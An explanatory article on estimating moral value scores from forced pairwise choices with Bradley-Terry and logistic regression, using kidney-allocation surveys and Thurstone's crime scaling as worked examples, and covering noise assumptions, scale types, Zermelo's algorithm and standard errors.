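# Estimating moral value scores from pairwise choices with logistic regression and Bradley-Terry models

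## What pairwise choices record and what a score adds

A moral value score is a number that a statistical model assigns to an option, such as a patient, an outcome or a wrongful act, based on choices between that option and others. A researcher repeatedly asks a person or a language model to choose between two options, then fits a statistical model, usually logistic regression or the closely related Bradley-Terry model, to find the scores that best account for the choices. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) lists applications to food banks, kidney allocation and self-driving cars that must endanger one group of people or another.

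Freedman (2020), in *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange*, gives a sample question from a kidney survey. Patient W.A. is 30, had one alcoholic drink a month before the diagnosis and has no other serious illness. Patient R.F. is 70, had five drinks a day and has skin cancer in remission. Only one of them can have the kidney, and the participant must choose between them, with no option to answer "neither" or "I can't decide". The answer adds one line to a data file, listing the participant, the two patients and the patient chosen.

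Over many answers those lines add up to counts. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, who ran that survey, explain the arithmetic with three imaginary patients, a, b and c, and 100 answers for every pair:

| Patient chosen | over a | over b | over c | Total, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | – | 63 | 72 | 135 |
| b | 37 | – | 58 | 95 |
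| c | 28 | 42 | – | 70 |

The items here are patients, and a judge is anyone who chooses between them. The table looks the same whether a hundred judges each compare a pair once or one judge compares it a hundred times. A count of 63 out of 100 can therefore mean that 37 people disagreed with the other 63, or that one person gave the less common answer 37 times.

### Why researchers ask for choices

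A rating from 0 to 100 can take about a hundred values, while a pairwise choice can take only two, and a researcher can always turn ratings into choices by checking which item was rated higher. But ratings are comparable only if every judge uses the scale in the same way, and judges do not. Some rate high, some rate low, and the same person may drift during a session. In *Supervised Scale Measurement I*, a lecture for political scientists, de Romémont gives the example of experts who place European parties on a left-right scale from 0 to 10. They find it hard to keep the numbers consistent across countries, but they may still be able to tell whether the British Labour Party is to the left of the German Social Democrats.

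Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested the two formats on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They gave each of seven tasks to 100 people and randomly assigned each person to either supply numbers or compare pairs. They then converted the numbers into comparisons so that they could count errors the same way for both formats. Direct comparison produced fewer errors and took less time in all seven tasks. In one task, people who judged which of two distances between cities was longer were wrong 17% of the time, compared with 46% for people who estimated the distances. The median time was 84 seconds for comparing and 305 seconds for estimating. If people compared two things by silently rating each one, the converted ratings should have been about as accurate as the direct comparisons, so the gap suggests that comparing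 is a different mental operation.

None of the seven tasks was moral, though, and moral questions have no answer key. Two of the tasks also lacked one, so Shah and colleagues counted disagreement between participants as error. On those two tasks, choices had only a small advantage over ratings, with error rates of 29% against 31% for advertising taglines and 22% against 27% for the relevance of search results. The case for using choices in moral surveys therefore rests more on speed, and on not needing a common rating scale, than on proven accuracy. Researchers also need many choices, because each one carries so little information.

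### What a forced choice leaves out

The data are the same whether a judge picks W.A. at once or after ten minutes of doubt, so a single choice doesn't show how strong the preference was. Researchers can recover some of this information when judges face many pairs, because judges tend to choose less consistently between items they value about equally. The methods for computing scores depend on this tendency. If a judge always chose consistently, researchers could rank the items but couldn't tell large gaps in value from small ones.

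People can waver for more than one reason, however. Flanigan and Si distinguish indifference from conflict. A person asked whether a runaway trolley should spare an old sandwich or a plastic bag is indifferent, with no reason to prefer either. If the choice is between their mother and a thousand strangers, they are conflicted because they have strong reasons on both sides. They may answer almost at random in either case, and the recorded choices don't show which case applies.

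People express this kind of conflict in interviews. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the American public about who should get a kidney. One participant had to choose between a patient who would gain ten years of life and had a dependent and another who would gain twenty and had none, and said "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." Flanigan and Si reviewed the transcripts, which each covered three comparisons, and found signs of indecision, such as going back and forth or discomfort with choosing, in 18 of the 20.

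*Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020) compared people who had to choose which of two patients should get a kidney with people who could also leave the decision to a coin flip. Each person answered 15 questions, with 60 people in the first group and 62 in the second. The second group chose the coin flip in 275 of 930 answers, about 30%. If a coin flip meant that the two patients seemed equally deserving, counting it as half a vote for each should have reproduced the forced result, but it did not. The more popular patient in each pair took 83% of the forced choices, but 77% under the half-vote count and 89% with the coin flips excluded. If the two groups were otherwise alike, people who would have liked to flip a coin must have given about seven in ten of their forced answers to the more popular patient, so they had a leaning but still did not want to decide. The paper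 lists several possible motives from psychology and philosophy, including two bad options, two very good options, advantages on both sides and a reluctance to play god.

Pairwise choices also do not record a judge's reasons. Keswani and colleagues found that half of the people they interviewed treated some feature of the patients in a non-linear way, for instance by giving it weight only past a threshold. Some ignored most features to keep the decision manageable, and some awarded points. Two judges can follow quite different rules and still agree on every pair in a short survey. A judge may also care about the pattern of decisions rather than any one of them. For example, someone who wants no group to bear an outsized share of the harm cannot decide a single case without knowing how the others turn out. Flanigan and Si prove that the strongest forms of such concerns cannot be detected from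 pairwise choices, however many a researcher collects.

### From counts to log-odds

In the table of imaginary patients, a won 63% of the choices against b. This share estimates the probability that a is chosen over b. The corresponding odds are 63 to 37, or 1.70. The log-odds, or logit, is the natural logarithm of the odds, here 0.53.

| Probability of choosing the first item | Odds | Log-odds |
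|---|---|---|
| 27% | 0.37 | −1 |
| 50% | 1 | 0 |
| 73% | 2.72 | 1 |
| 88% | 7.39 | 2 |
| 95% | 20.1 | 3 |

Log-odds suit comparisons because swapping the two items only flips the sign, and because they have no upper limit. Equal steps in log-odds change the probability less the farther they are from zero. Going from 0 to 1 adds 23 percentage points, while going from 2 to 3 adds 7.

A latent score is an unobserved number that the model assigns to an item. In the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of choosing one item over another equal the difference between their latent scores, so an item that scores 1 higher than another has a 73% chance of being chosen over it. Many publications instead report the exponential of the latent score, which is always positive and is called worth. For the three patients, Freedman and colleagues obtain worths of 1.00, 0.57 and 0.40, which correspond to latent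 scores of 0, −0.56 and −0.92.

These scores do not reproduce the counts exactly. The observed log-odds of a over b (0.53) and of b over c (0.32) sum to 0.85, but the log-odds of a over c are 0.94. The model cannot match all three, because the gap between the scores of a and c must equal the gap between a and b plus the gap between b and c. It predicts 64% for a over b, 71% for a over c and 59% for b over c, where the counts were 63, 72 and 58. A score therefore adds the assumption that each patient has a single number that stays the same in every pairing. This assumption lets the researcher predict choices for pairs that no judge has seen.

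### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

What a reader can conclude from a set of scores depends on the type of scale they form. An ordinal scale, like finishing places in a race, fixes only the order, so it can show that judges favour a over b and b over c. An interval scale, like Celsius, also fixes the relative sizes of the gaps but not the zero point. Saying that one gap is twice as large as another requires at least an interval scale. Saying that one thing is worth four times as much as another requires a ratio scale, which has a true zero, like weight in kilograms.

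Latent scores form an interval scale at best, and only if the model is right about how gaps between scores turn into probabilities. De Romémont points out that adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction. The three patients could have scores of 10, 9.44 and 9.08 instead of 0, −0.56 and −0.92. In both versions, the gap between a and b is about 1.6 times the gap between b and c. The ratio of a's score to b's is meaningless because it depends on which constant is added.

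*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) shows that worths are unique up to a common multiplier, so the ratio between the worths of a and c stays at 2.5 whatever the multiplier. This ratio is the odds of choosing a over c, which means the model predicts that judges will choose a over c 2.5 times as often as they choose c over a. To conclude that a matters 2.5 times as much, we have to assume that the odds rise in proportion to value rather than, say, with its square, and we cannot tell from the choices alone which is right.

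Freedman and colleagues estimated a worth of 1.00 for their top patient profile and 0.24 for the runner-up, but they warn that saving a patient of the top type need not be more than four times as important. They were studying kidney exchanges, in which patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors, and they used the worths only to break ties between equally large sets of transplants. An ordinal scale was enough for this purpose, since their simulated exchange matched nearly the same patients when they replaced the worths with evenly spaced numbers in the same order, starting 1, 0.999, 0.998.

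### Three readings of a score

Suppose a paper reports that patient a scores higher than patient c. On the most modest reading, the score summarizes past choices, and the result means that judges in this survey, given this wording, tended to pick a. De Romémont recommends roughly this reading and warns students not to assume that the model has found a real quantity that drives the outcomes.

In most moral surveys, researchers go further and treat the score as a measure of what the judge values. Freedman and colleagues call their scores "one measure of the value" that participants collectively place on saving each type of patient. This interpretation requires judges to answer the question the researcher had in mind. In an example from de Romémont, coders asked which of two politicians is more charismatic instead name the one they would vote for, so the scores measure voting preference. The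 interpretation also requires values to remain stable long enough to measure. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) reports a study in which participants answered kidney questions in ten separate sessions. Models fitted to different sessions made significantly different predictions, so even a score that perfectly summarises one session can mispredict the next.

A higher score for *a* also does not establish that *a* really has the better claim to the kidney. A respectable argument for reading scores this way comes from voting theory, where one line of work, cited by Freedman and colleagues, treats votes as noisy estimates of an underlying truth. The argument works when the voters' errors scatter around the truth and cancel out. A prejudice that most judges share does not cancel out, and it moves the score just as a good reason would. Freedman and colleagues note that people often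 show racial and gender biases that they reject on reflection. Inferring what judges ought to choose from what they do choose requires a moral argument, which collecting more choices of the same kind cannot replace.

### A short history

In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed that each thing a person compares produces a fluctuating impression, and he showed how to place things on a scale from the share of comparisons each one wins. He started with stimuli such as weights and handwriting samples and soon moved on to attitudes and values. In 1929 the mathematician Ernst Zermelo published a way to rate chess players from incomplete tournaments. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry independently rediscovered his model in 1952, and it is now named after them, as Hamilton and colleagues recount. In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived it from the axiom that the odds of choosing one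 option over another do not depend on which other options are available. In the 1970s the economist Daniel McFadden developed the conditional logit, which explains choices by the features of the options, such as the price and duration of a journey. Researchers began using these tools in moral surveys in the 2010s. The best known of these surveys is the Moral Machine, an online collection of dilemmas for self-driving cars. Developers of language models now use the Bradley-Terry model to learn from people's choices between two answers, and researchers have begun to give moral choices to the language models themselves.

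## How the models link scores to choices

To predict a choice from scores, a researcher needs a rule that turns the gap between two scores into a probability. In most models, this rule comes from the same simple account of how people choose. A patient's claim to the kidney seems stronger to a judge on some occasions than on others, and the judge picks whichever patient seems to have the stronger claim at that moment.

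In symbols, the perceived value of a is its latent score s(a) plus random noise e(a). The judge chooses a over b when

s(a) + e(a) > s(b) + e(b)

or, after rearranging, when

s(a) − s(b) > e(b) − e(a).

Patient a therefore wins whenever its lead in score exceeds the difference between the two noise terms, which is more likely when the lead is large. Economists call any model of this form a random utility model. To calculate probabilities, the researcher has to assume a distribution for the noise, and each distribution gives a different curve relating the score gap to the probability that a wins.

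In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), Thurstone left open what the noise is. He called the momentary impression a "discriminal process" and told readers they could think of it as psychical, neural, chemical or electrical. As evidence that it fluctuates, he noted that people give different answers about the same pair on different occasions. He was also cautious about the scale of values, calling it "at best an artificial construct".

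### Normal noise and the Thurstone model

Thurstone gave the noise a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The difference between two such noise terms is then normal too, which leads to his equation:

s(a) − s(b) = z × √(σ(a)² + σ(b)² − 2rσ(a)σ(b))

The value z is the point on a standard normal curve that has the observed share of choices below it, so a share of 50% gives 0, 63% gives 0.33 and 95% gives 1.64. σ(a) and σ(b) are the standard deviations of the noise in each item, and r is the correlation between the two noise terms. The square root is the standard deviation of the difference between the noise terms.

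A researcher cannot solve this equation in its full form, because each pair supplies one observed share but adds its own unknown correlation, r, so there are always more unknowns than equations. Thurstone calculated that if r is the same for every pair, five items are enough to solve it, since they give ten equations for nine unknowns. His simplest version, Case V, sets r to zero and makes the noise equally large for every item. This reduces the equation to s(a) − s(b) = 1.41z, measured in units of one item's noise.

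Of the people choosing between the three imaginary kidney patients, 63% chose a over b and 58% chose b over c. From these percentages, Case V gives a score gap of 0.47 between a and b and 0.29 between b and c, using the probit curve.

### Gumbel noise and the Bradley-Terry model

The same account leads to the Bradley-Terry model if the noise terms are independent and instead follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side. The worth of a, written w(a), is the exponential of its score. The derivation takes three steps.

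1. The probability that the perceived value of b falls below some level x is exp(−w(b)e^(−x)).
2. The judge chooses a at level x if the perceived value of a is x and that of b is lower. Multiplying the probability density of a at x by the expression in step 1 gives w(a)e^(−x) × exp(−[w(a) + w(b)]e^(−x)).
3. Adding this up over every possible level x gives w(a) / (w(a) + w(b)).

The Bradley-Terry model gives the probability of choosing a over b as w(a) / (w(a) + w(b)), where w is an option's worth. The probability of choosing b is w(b) / (w(a) + w(b)), so the odds of a over b are w(a) / w(b). Taking the logarithm gives the model's other form, in which the log-odds equal the gap between the scores, s(a) − s(b), where s = log w. Solving for the probability of choosing a gives the S-shaped logistic curve, 1 / (1 + e^(−gap)), which is why economists call the same model a logit model.

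Hamilton and colleagues recount a 1967 argument by Thompson and Singh for why the noise might follow a Gumbel distribution. The argument assumes that an impression arises from many small stimuli. If the mind averages them, the impression varies normally, which gives Thurstone's model. If only the strongest stimulus counts, the impression follows a Gumbel distribution for most common types of stimulus. In the kidney survey, the question would be whether a judge averages many considerations about a patient or responds only to the strongest one.

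Pairwise choices can't show whether the noise is Gumbel. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, showed that other kinds of independent noise also lead to the Bradley-Terry probabilities for pairs, because the model needs only the difference between two noise terms to follow a logistic distribution. Gumbel noise becomes the only candidate once judges also choose from sets of three. Hamilton and colleagues report that models fitted with the normal and logistic curves are usually very similar, so the choice between the curves makes little practical difference in most data.

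### Luce's axiom and independence of irrelevant alternatives

Luce reached the same formula without mentioning noise. Under his choice axiom, removing an option doesn't change the ratio between the other options' shares of the choices. Suppose judges could give the kidney to any of the three patients, and they chose a 51% of the time, b 29% and c 20%. If c drops out, a and b still divide the choices 51 to 29, so a now wins 64%. If we use the shares from the full set as worths, any two items split the choices in proportion to their worths. The share for a is then w(a) / (w(a) + w(b)), as in the Bradley-Terry model.

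The axiom implies that the odds of choosing a over b stay the same whatever other options are available, a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives. It often fails when options resemble each other. Suppose judges are evenly split between a and b, and a third patient arrives whose profile is identical to b's. Under independence, a and b keep even odds, and the two identical patients must also have even odds, so each of the three gets a third of the choices. But judges might first decide between the two types of patient and then pick at random between the identical ones. Patient a would then get half the choices and the other two a quarter each.

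Yellott examined a milder requirement than Luce's axiom. A person choosing between coffee, tea and milk should choose coffee just as often when offered the same number of identical cups of each. This seems hard to deny, but in Thurstone's framework with independent, identically distributed noise, it implies that the noise is Gumbel and therefore that Luce's full axiom holds.

Independence of irrelevant alternatives places little restriction on a survey made up of pairs, because no question contains a third option to add or remove. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024), in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule*, call the choice axiom "vacuous for binary choice". A different condition, the product rule, does restrict pairwise choices, by requiring a circle of choices to be equally probable in both directions. For the three patients, the probability of choosing a over b, b over c and c over a is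 0.63 × 0.58 × 0.28, or 10.2%. The probability of the opposite circle, a over c, c over b and b over a, is 0.72 × 0.42 × 0.37, or 11.2%. The Bradley-Terry model requires these two probabilities to be equal. Conversely, any set of pairwise probabilities that obeys the product rule can be represented by Bradley-Terry scores.

A survey can't contradict the model unless some of its comparisons form a circle, such as a with b, b with c and c with a. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm show that if a, b and c each appear only against a fourth option d, some set of scores will match the shares of judges choosing each option exactly, whatever those shares are. A researcher who compares every patient with one standard patient will therefore always get a perfect fit, which is no evidence that the model is right.

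Some derivations of the Bradley-Terry model make no psychological assumptions. Hamilton and colleagues describe one in which the researcher asks for probabilities that match each item's total number of wins and are otherwise as uncertain as possible, which again gives the Bradley-Terry model. Someone who uses the model only to summarise past choices can rely on this kind of derivation without assuming anything about noise in the judge's mind. The noise matters when the researcher wants to interpret gaps between scores as differences in value.

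### Distances come from inconsistency

In *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values*, also from 1927, Thurstone gave 266 students at the University of Chicago a list of 19 offences, from vagrancy to homicide, arranged in all 171 possible pairs. The students underlined the more serious offence in each pair and, if the two seemed equal, had to guess. Thurstone wrote that if 90% of judges call crime A worse than crime B, while 55% call B worse than C, then A and B must lie much farther apart on a scale of seriousness than B and C.

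The same reasoning applies to one judge who answers the same question many times. If the judge chooses A over B 60% of the time, the log-odds are 0.41. At 95%, they are 2.94, so the model makes the gap between the two scores about seven times as large. The judge never says how much better A is, so the model infers the size of the gap from how often the judge chose B.

This is why we can learn only the order of the scores from a perfectly consistent judge. Someone who always chooses A over B and B over C could have scores of 3, 2 and 1 or of 300, 2 and 1, if there is too little noise to change an answer. Fitting software then pushes the estimated gaps between scores towards infinity. Thurstone's method has the same problem when a group is unanimous. Trynes (1993) asked 78 students and army personnel in New Zealand to compare ten crimes, from murder to the possession and use of cannabis. The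 answers were unanimous or nearly so for so many of the 45 pairs that she turned to a scaling method designed for incomplete data.

Noise also sets the unit of measurement. If a judge's noise doubles while the underlying values stay the same, every fitted gap halves, so tired or distracted judges seem to care less about every difference. This is one reason researchers cannot directly compare two judges' scores.

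### How the noise curve changes the gaps

The researcher uses a noise curve to convert shares into gaps, so a different curve produces different gaps from the same choices. The table shows the size of each gap relative to the gap for a 60% share, which is set at 1. The straight line assumes that every difference in noise within a fixed range is equally likely. The Cauchy curve has very long tails, so it assumes that the judge's impressions are occasionally far from their usual level.

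| Share choosing A over B | Normal | Logistic | Straight line | Cauchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 75% | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| 95% | 6.5 | 7.3 | 4.5 | 19 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 11.3 | 4.9 | 98 |

A larger share means a larger gap in every column, so the order is the same. The sizes also hardly differ up to about 75%, but the curves diverge when judges are nearly unanimous. Going from 95% to 99% widens the gap by 9% on the straight line and by 56% on the logistic curve, and makes it five times as large on the Cauchy curve. Surveys also estimate these shares worst on the log-odds scale. One changed answer in a hundred moves the logistic gap by 0.04 when judges are evenly split, but by 0.70 when the share rises from 98% to 99%.

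Thurstone thought the choices themselves could be used to identify the right curve. The gap from a to c should equal the gap from a to b plus the gap from b to c, and he reasoned that only the right curve would make all such sums work. He reported that rectangular noise, in which all fluctuations within a range are equally likely, produced gross discrepancies with experimental data, and he suggested trying triangular and other shapes. But the test needs a lot of data. For the three kidney patients, the z values on the normal curve add up to 0.53, while the direct comparison gives 0.58. The sum is a little under 10% too low, much as it was for the log-odds, and with 100 answers per pair, chance could easily account for either shortfall.

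Even the order of the scores depends on an assumption about the noise. If every item's noise is independent and has the same distribution, the item chosen more than half the time must have the higher score. Without that assumption, it can have the lower score. Suppose a judge always values patient a at 0. Patient b has a young child. On 60% of occasions, the judge barely thinks of the child and values b at −1. On the other 40%, the thought of the child is overwhelming and the judge values b at 4. The average value of b is 1, which is higher than a's, but the judge chooses a 60% of the time.

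*Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2021) points out that researchers can't infer preferences from noisy choices alone without some assumption about how the noise is distributed. It proposes using response times as extra evidence, and proves that if they meet a certain condition, choices reveal which option a person prefers whatever the distribution of the noise. Surveys that record only the chosen option can't use this method.

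### What the models assume about items and judges

The standard models assume a noise curve and also that the items differ along one dimension. Thurstone (1929) made the second assumption explicit in *The Measurement of Psychological Value*, postulating that a measurement describes only one attribute of an object. But people making moral judgments may use different attributes for different pairs. Someone might compare two assaults by the injury they caused, two frauds by the money lost, and an assault with a fraud by whether the victim was helpless.

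Thurstone's crime survey may be an example of this. When the students compared homicide and rape directly, 56% called homicide more serious. But rape scored highest on the fitted scale, which also draws on comparisons with the other offences. Thurstone suggested that unreliable data might explain the mismatch. With 266 students, 56% is about two standard errors from an even split, so chance is a possible explanation. The students may also have used a different standard for these two crimes than for the rest.

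The models also assume that the noise is equally large for every item. In *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, another 1927 paper, Thurstone worked through an example with three handwriting specimens, A, B and C, each harder to judge than the one before and with 1.5 times as much noise. He placed them so that 71% of judges preferred B to A and 71% preferred C to B. The gap between B and C is 1.5 times the gap between A and B, even though the equal shares suggest equal gaps, because more noise means that a larger gap is needed to produce the same share. Noise may also differ among kidney patients. A judge who sees a man's five drinks a day as an illness on some days and as a choice on others will value him much less consistently than a patient whose only distinguishing feature is her age.

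Thurstone admitted in the crime study that assuming equal noise was "not theoretically satisfactory", but the calculation was unmanageable without it. When he later estimated the noise for each offence separately, he got different values, such as 0.44 for seduction and 0.61 for forgery. Using those values and the two scores, he predicted that 83% of students would call seduction the worse crime, and 82% did. Some of his other predictions were off by as much as 8 or 9 percentage points.

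The noise in one item may also depend on the other item in the pair. Thurstone described two ways this might happen. A judge in a generous mood sees more merit in both specimens, so the two noise terms rise and fall together. Contrast has the opposite effect, because an unusually fine specimen makes the other look worse. A patient who has two drinks a day could seem careful next to a heavy drinker but careless next to someone who never drinks. The models give each patient a single score, so they cannot represent this change.

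Shared features can have a similar effect. If both patients drink heavily, the judge's attitude to drinking that day affects both equally and cancels out, so the choice depends on their other differences. Suppose the patients' values differ by 0.5 standard deviations of one item's noise, and the noise is normal. The judge picks the better patient 64% of the time if the two noise terms are independent, but 79% of the time if their correlation is 0.8. A researcher who assumes independence would therefore overestimate the difference in value between similar patients.

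He and Natenzon (2023), in *Moderate Utility*, criticise standard models for ignoring how differentiated the two options are. They discuss a range of cases that violate strong transitivity, which Bradley-Terry and Case V both require. Under strong transitivity, judges who favour a over b and b over c must favour a over c at least as consistently as in the more consistent of those two pairs. He and Natenzon propose a model that requires only that the preference for a over c be at least as consistent as the less consistent of the other two.

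Each answer should also be independent of the judge's earlier answers. A judge who has just given three kidneys in a row to younger patients may feel that an older patient should get the next one. Another may repeat an earlier decision to be consistent. Ten identical answers would then reflect one act of judgment, but the model counts them as ten pieces of evidence that the score gap is large.

Finally, the models assume a judge whose scores stay the same throughout. Thurstone derived his law for one person who answers the same questions repeatedly, but his crime data contained one set of answers from each of 266 people. He called this "a weak point in the argument". To apply the law to a group, he had to assume that opinions about each offence cluster around a common average and that extreme views are rarer than moderate ones. But moral opinion can split into camps. If 60 judges always favour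 the younger patient and 40 always favour the sicker one, the pooled share of 60% gives a small score gap of 0.41, the same as if every judge found the two patients nearly equal.

### Whether consistency tracks value

Defenders of these models can cite a large body of evidence that people make more errors when two things are close together. Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani (2022), in *The gradual nature of economic errors*, describe the pattern as overwhelmingly established for simple judgments such as which sound is louder, which line is longer or which number is larger. People also take longer over the close cases. Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani then studied economic decisions in which one option was objectively better, whatever a person's attitude to risk, and again found that errors became gradually more common as the options came closer in value.

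If a researcher estimates people's values with a random utility model and then finds that choices are less consistent where the estimated values are close, the finding is partly circular, because that relationship is built into the model. Economic tasks with known answers avoid this problem, since the researcher can calculate the distance between the options before anyone chooses. Moral questions have no such independent measure. Still, the evidence from judgments of sounds, lines and money makes it reasonable to expect similar inconsistency between close options in moral choices, especially where a judge weighs amounts such as years of life or numbers of people.

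Consistent choices are weaker evidence of a large difference in value when a judge follows a firm rule. For example, a judge might always give the kidney to the younger of two otherwise similar patients, because some rule is needed and this one seems fair. If this judge picks a 40-year-old over an otherwise identical 41-year-old in 99 of 100 trials, the model assigns a score gap of 4.6. If the same judge picks a patient who would gain twenty years of life over one who would gain ten in 90 of 100 trials, the gap is 2.2. The model therefore counts one year of age about twice as much as ten extra years of life, although the judge may consider the single year trivial. The judge chooses consistently because the rule applies however small the age difference is.

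Alós-Ferrer and Mihm discuss two-stage models from economics that allow for something like this. A criterion first discards some of the options, and the logistic rule then applies to those that remain. When the criterion discards one of two patients, the judge chooses the other with certainty, and the choice carries no information about how far apart their scores are. Conflicting values cause the opposite error. If a judge wavers between their mother and a thousand strangers, the model gives the two similar scores, no matter how much is at stake.

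A survey can expose a firm rule if it compares both patients with a third. Suppose the judge picks the 40-year-old over a third patient, who has a quite different profile, 60% of the time. Given the gap of 4.6, the model predicts that the judge would pick the 41-year-old over that same patient only 1.5% of the time. A judge who thinks one year hardly matters would do so nearly 60% of the time. If the survey never pairs the 41-year-old with the third patient, the researcher can't see this mismatch and reports the large gap.

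## Fitting scores to choice data

A researcher can fit the Bradley-Terry model with any program for logistic regression, a standard method that predicts the log-odds of a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum of predictors. Each item gets one predictor. In the row for a pair, it equals +1 if the item comes first in the pair, −1 if it comes second and 0 if it does not take part. The weight that the program finds for an item's predictor is that item's latent score. The 300 answers about the three imaginary kidney patients fill three rows:

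| Pair | a | b | c | First patient chosen | Second patient chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | +1 | −1 | 0 | 63 | 37 |
| a and c | +1 | 0 | −1 | 72 | 28 |
| b and c | 0 | +1 | −1 | 58 | 42 |

Columns a, b and c form the design matrix. The weighted sum in the top row is s(a) − s(b), which, in the model, equals the log-odds of choosing a over b.

Most programs also add an intercept, a constant that enters every row, which the researcher has to switch off. It gives a fixed advantage to whichever patient the row lists first. With these data, the intercept would be −0.09, the model would match all three shares exactly, and the gap between a and b would grow from 0.56 to 0.62. But the rows list the patients alphabetically, so neither the exact match nor the larger gap would mean anything.

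### The likelihood

The program looks for the scores that make the recorded answers most probable. Statisticians call this maximum likelihood, and they work with the logarithm of the probability, because logarithms turn a product over hundreds of answers into a sum. If c(i, j) is the number of times judges chose item i over item j, and w is an item's worth, the log-likelihood is

L = sum over all i and j of c(i, j) × log[ w(i) / (w(i) + w(j)) ]

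For the three patients, the sum has six terms, starting with 63 × log[w(a) / (w(a) + w(b))]. If all three had the same worth, every answer would have a probability of one half and L would be 300 × log 0.5, or −208. With the best-fitting scores, L is −193.

At the maximum, a small change in any score leaves L unchanged. The slope of L with respect to a's score is

135 − 100 × [P(a over b) + P(a over c)]

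This is the number of wins patient a had minus the number the model predicts. Setting it to zero for every patient makes the fitted model predict each patient's total number of wins exactly.

The fit therefore depends only on these totals and the number of answers per pair. Hamilton and colleagues list this property as one of the ways to derive the model. It also means that different sets of choices can produce the same scores. Suppose the judges had instead chosen a over b all 100 times, b over c 95 times and c over a 65 times. These choices are circular, but the patients still have 135, 95 and 70 wins, so their scores and the usual standard errors do not change. Only a comparison of predicted and observed shares would reveal the problem, because the model would predict that a wins 71% of the choices against c, when it won 35%.

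If every pair has the same number of answers, the scores also rank the items by total wins. If some pairs have more answers than others, the two rankings may differ, because the same number of wins gives an item a higher score when it faced stronger opponents.

### Zermelo's algorithm

No formula gives the worths directly, because each item's predicted wins depend on the worths of all the others. Zermelo's solution was to rearrange the condition on wins so that one worth stands alone on the left:

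w(i) = wins of i / [ sum over j of n(i, j) / (w(i) + w(j)) ]

Here n(i, j) is the number of answers about the pair. The researcher puts guesses for the worths into the right-hand side, calculates new worths and repeats. If every worth starts at 1, the first round gives 135 / (100/2 + 100/2) = 1.35 for a, 0.95 for b and 0.70 for c. Dividing all three by 1.35 returns a to 1.

| Round | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
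| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.704 | 0.519 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.624 | 0.437 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.592 | 0.415 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.574 | 0.404 |
| Final | 1 | 0.571 | 0.402 |

*MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models* (Hunter, 2004) placed procedures of this kind in a general theory called minorization–maximization, or MM. L is hard to maximise because each term −log(w(i) + w(j)) combines two unknown worths. An MM algorithm replaces each of these terms with a straight-line function that touches it at the current guess and lies below it everywhere else. The simplified total splits into a separate piece for each item, which is easy to maximise. Because this total equals L at the current guess and never exceeds it, a step that raises the total also raises L. *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (2022) notes that for the Bradley–Terry model this method is exactly Zermelo's algorithm.

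The procedure reaches the right answer from any positive starting guess if the data meet a condition described below, but it can be slow. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) discusses a variant that was much faster in numerical experiments. For a moral survey with a few hundred items, the choice of algorithm hardly matters, since L has a single peak and every sound method finds it. Freedman and colleagues used BradleyTerry2, a package for the statistics program R.

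### Checking the fit and finding the standard errors

The final worths of 1, 0.571 and 0.402 correspond to latent scores of 0, −0.56 and −0.91. (Taking the logarithm of the rounded worth, 0.40, gives the −0.92 quoted earlier.) They reproduce the total wins, though not the separate counts behind them:

| Patient | Predicted wins | Predicted total | Observed total |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 63.7 over b, 71.3 over c | 135 | 135 |
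| b | 36.3 over a, 58.7 over c | 95 | 95 |
| c | 28.7 over a, 41.3 over b | 70 | 70 |

How precisely the data determine the scores depends on how sharply L falls away from its peak. If the model predicts that one item wins with probability p, each answer about the pair adds p(1 − p) to this sharpness. One hundred answers add 23.1 for a and b, 20.5 for a and c, and 24.2 for b and c. With a's score fixed at 0, the remaining two scores have the information matrix

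| | b | c |
|---|---|---|
| b | 23.1 + 24.2 = 47.4 (summed before rounding) | −24.2 |
| c | −24.2 | 20.5 + 24.2 = 44.7 |

Inverting the matrix gives variances of 0.029 for b and 0.031 for c, and a covariance of 0.016. The standard errors are the square roots of the variances, 0.17 for b and 0.18 for c.

The variance of the gap between b and c is 0.029 + 0.031 − 2 × 0.016, so its standard error is 0.17. A reader who had only the two standard errors and treated them as independent would get 0.25, which is too large because both scores are measured from a, and an error in a's results shifts them together. Readers therefore can't test most of the gaps when a publication prints only a standard error for each item.

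The gap between the scores of b and c is 0.35, with a 95% interval from 0.02 to 0.68. This means b's worth could be anywhere from almost equal to c's to about twice as large. A hundred answers per pair are barely enough to establish the order of these two patients.

### Fixing one score

Only the gaps between scores affect the predictions, so the researcher must add a constraint to get a single solution. Freedman and colleagues set the top item's worth to 1. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (Licht, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) describes the two usual choices, which are to fix the score of a reference item or to require that the scores sum to zero. Under the sum-to-zero rule, the three patients score 0.49, −0.07 and −0.42. The choice of constraint does not change the gaps or their standard errors.

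The choice of reference item does affect how a chart looks. The reference has no standard error because the researcher chose its score, but a reader may mistake the missing error bar for certainty. If c were the reference instead, a would have a standard error of 0.18 and c would have none.

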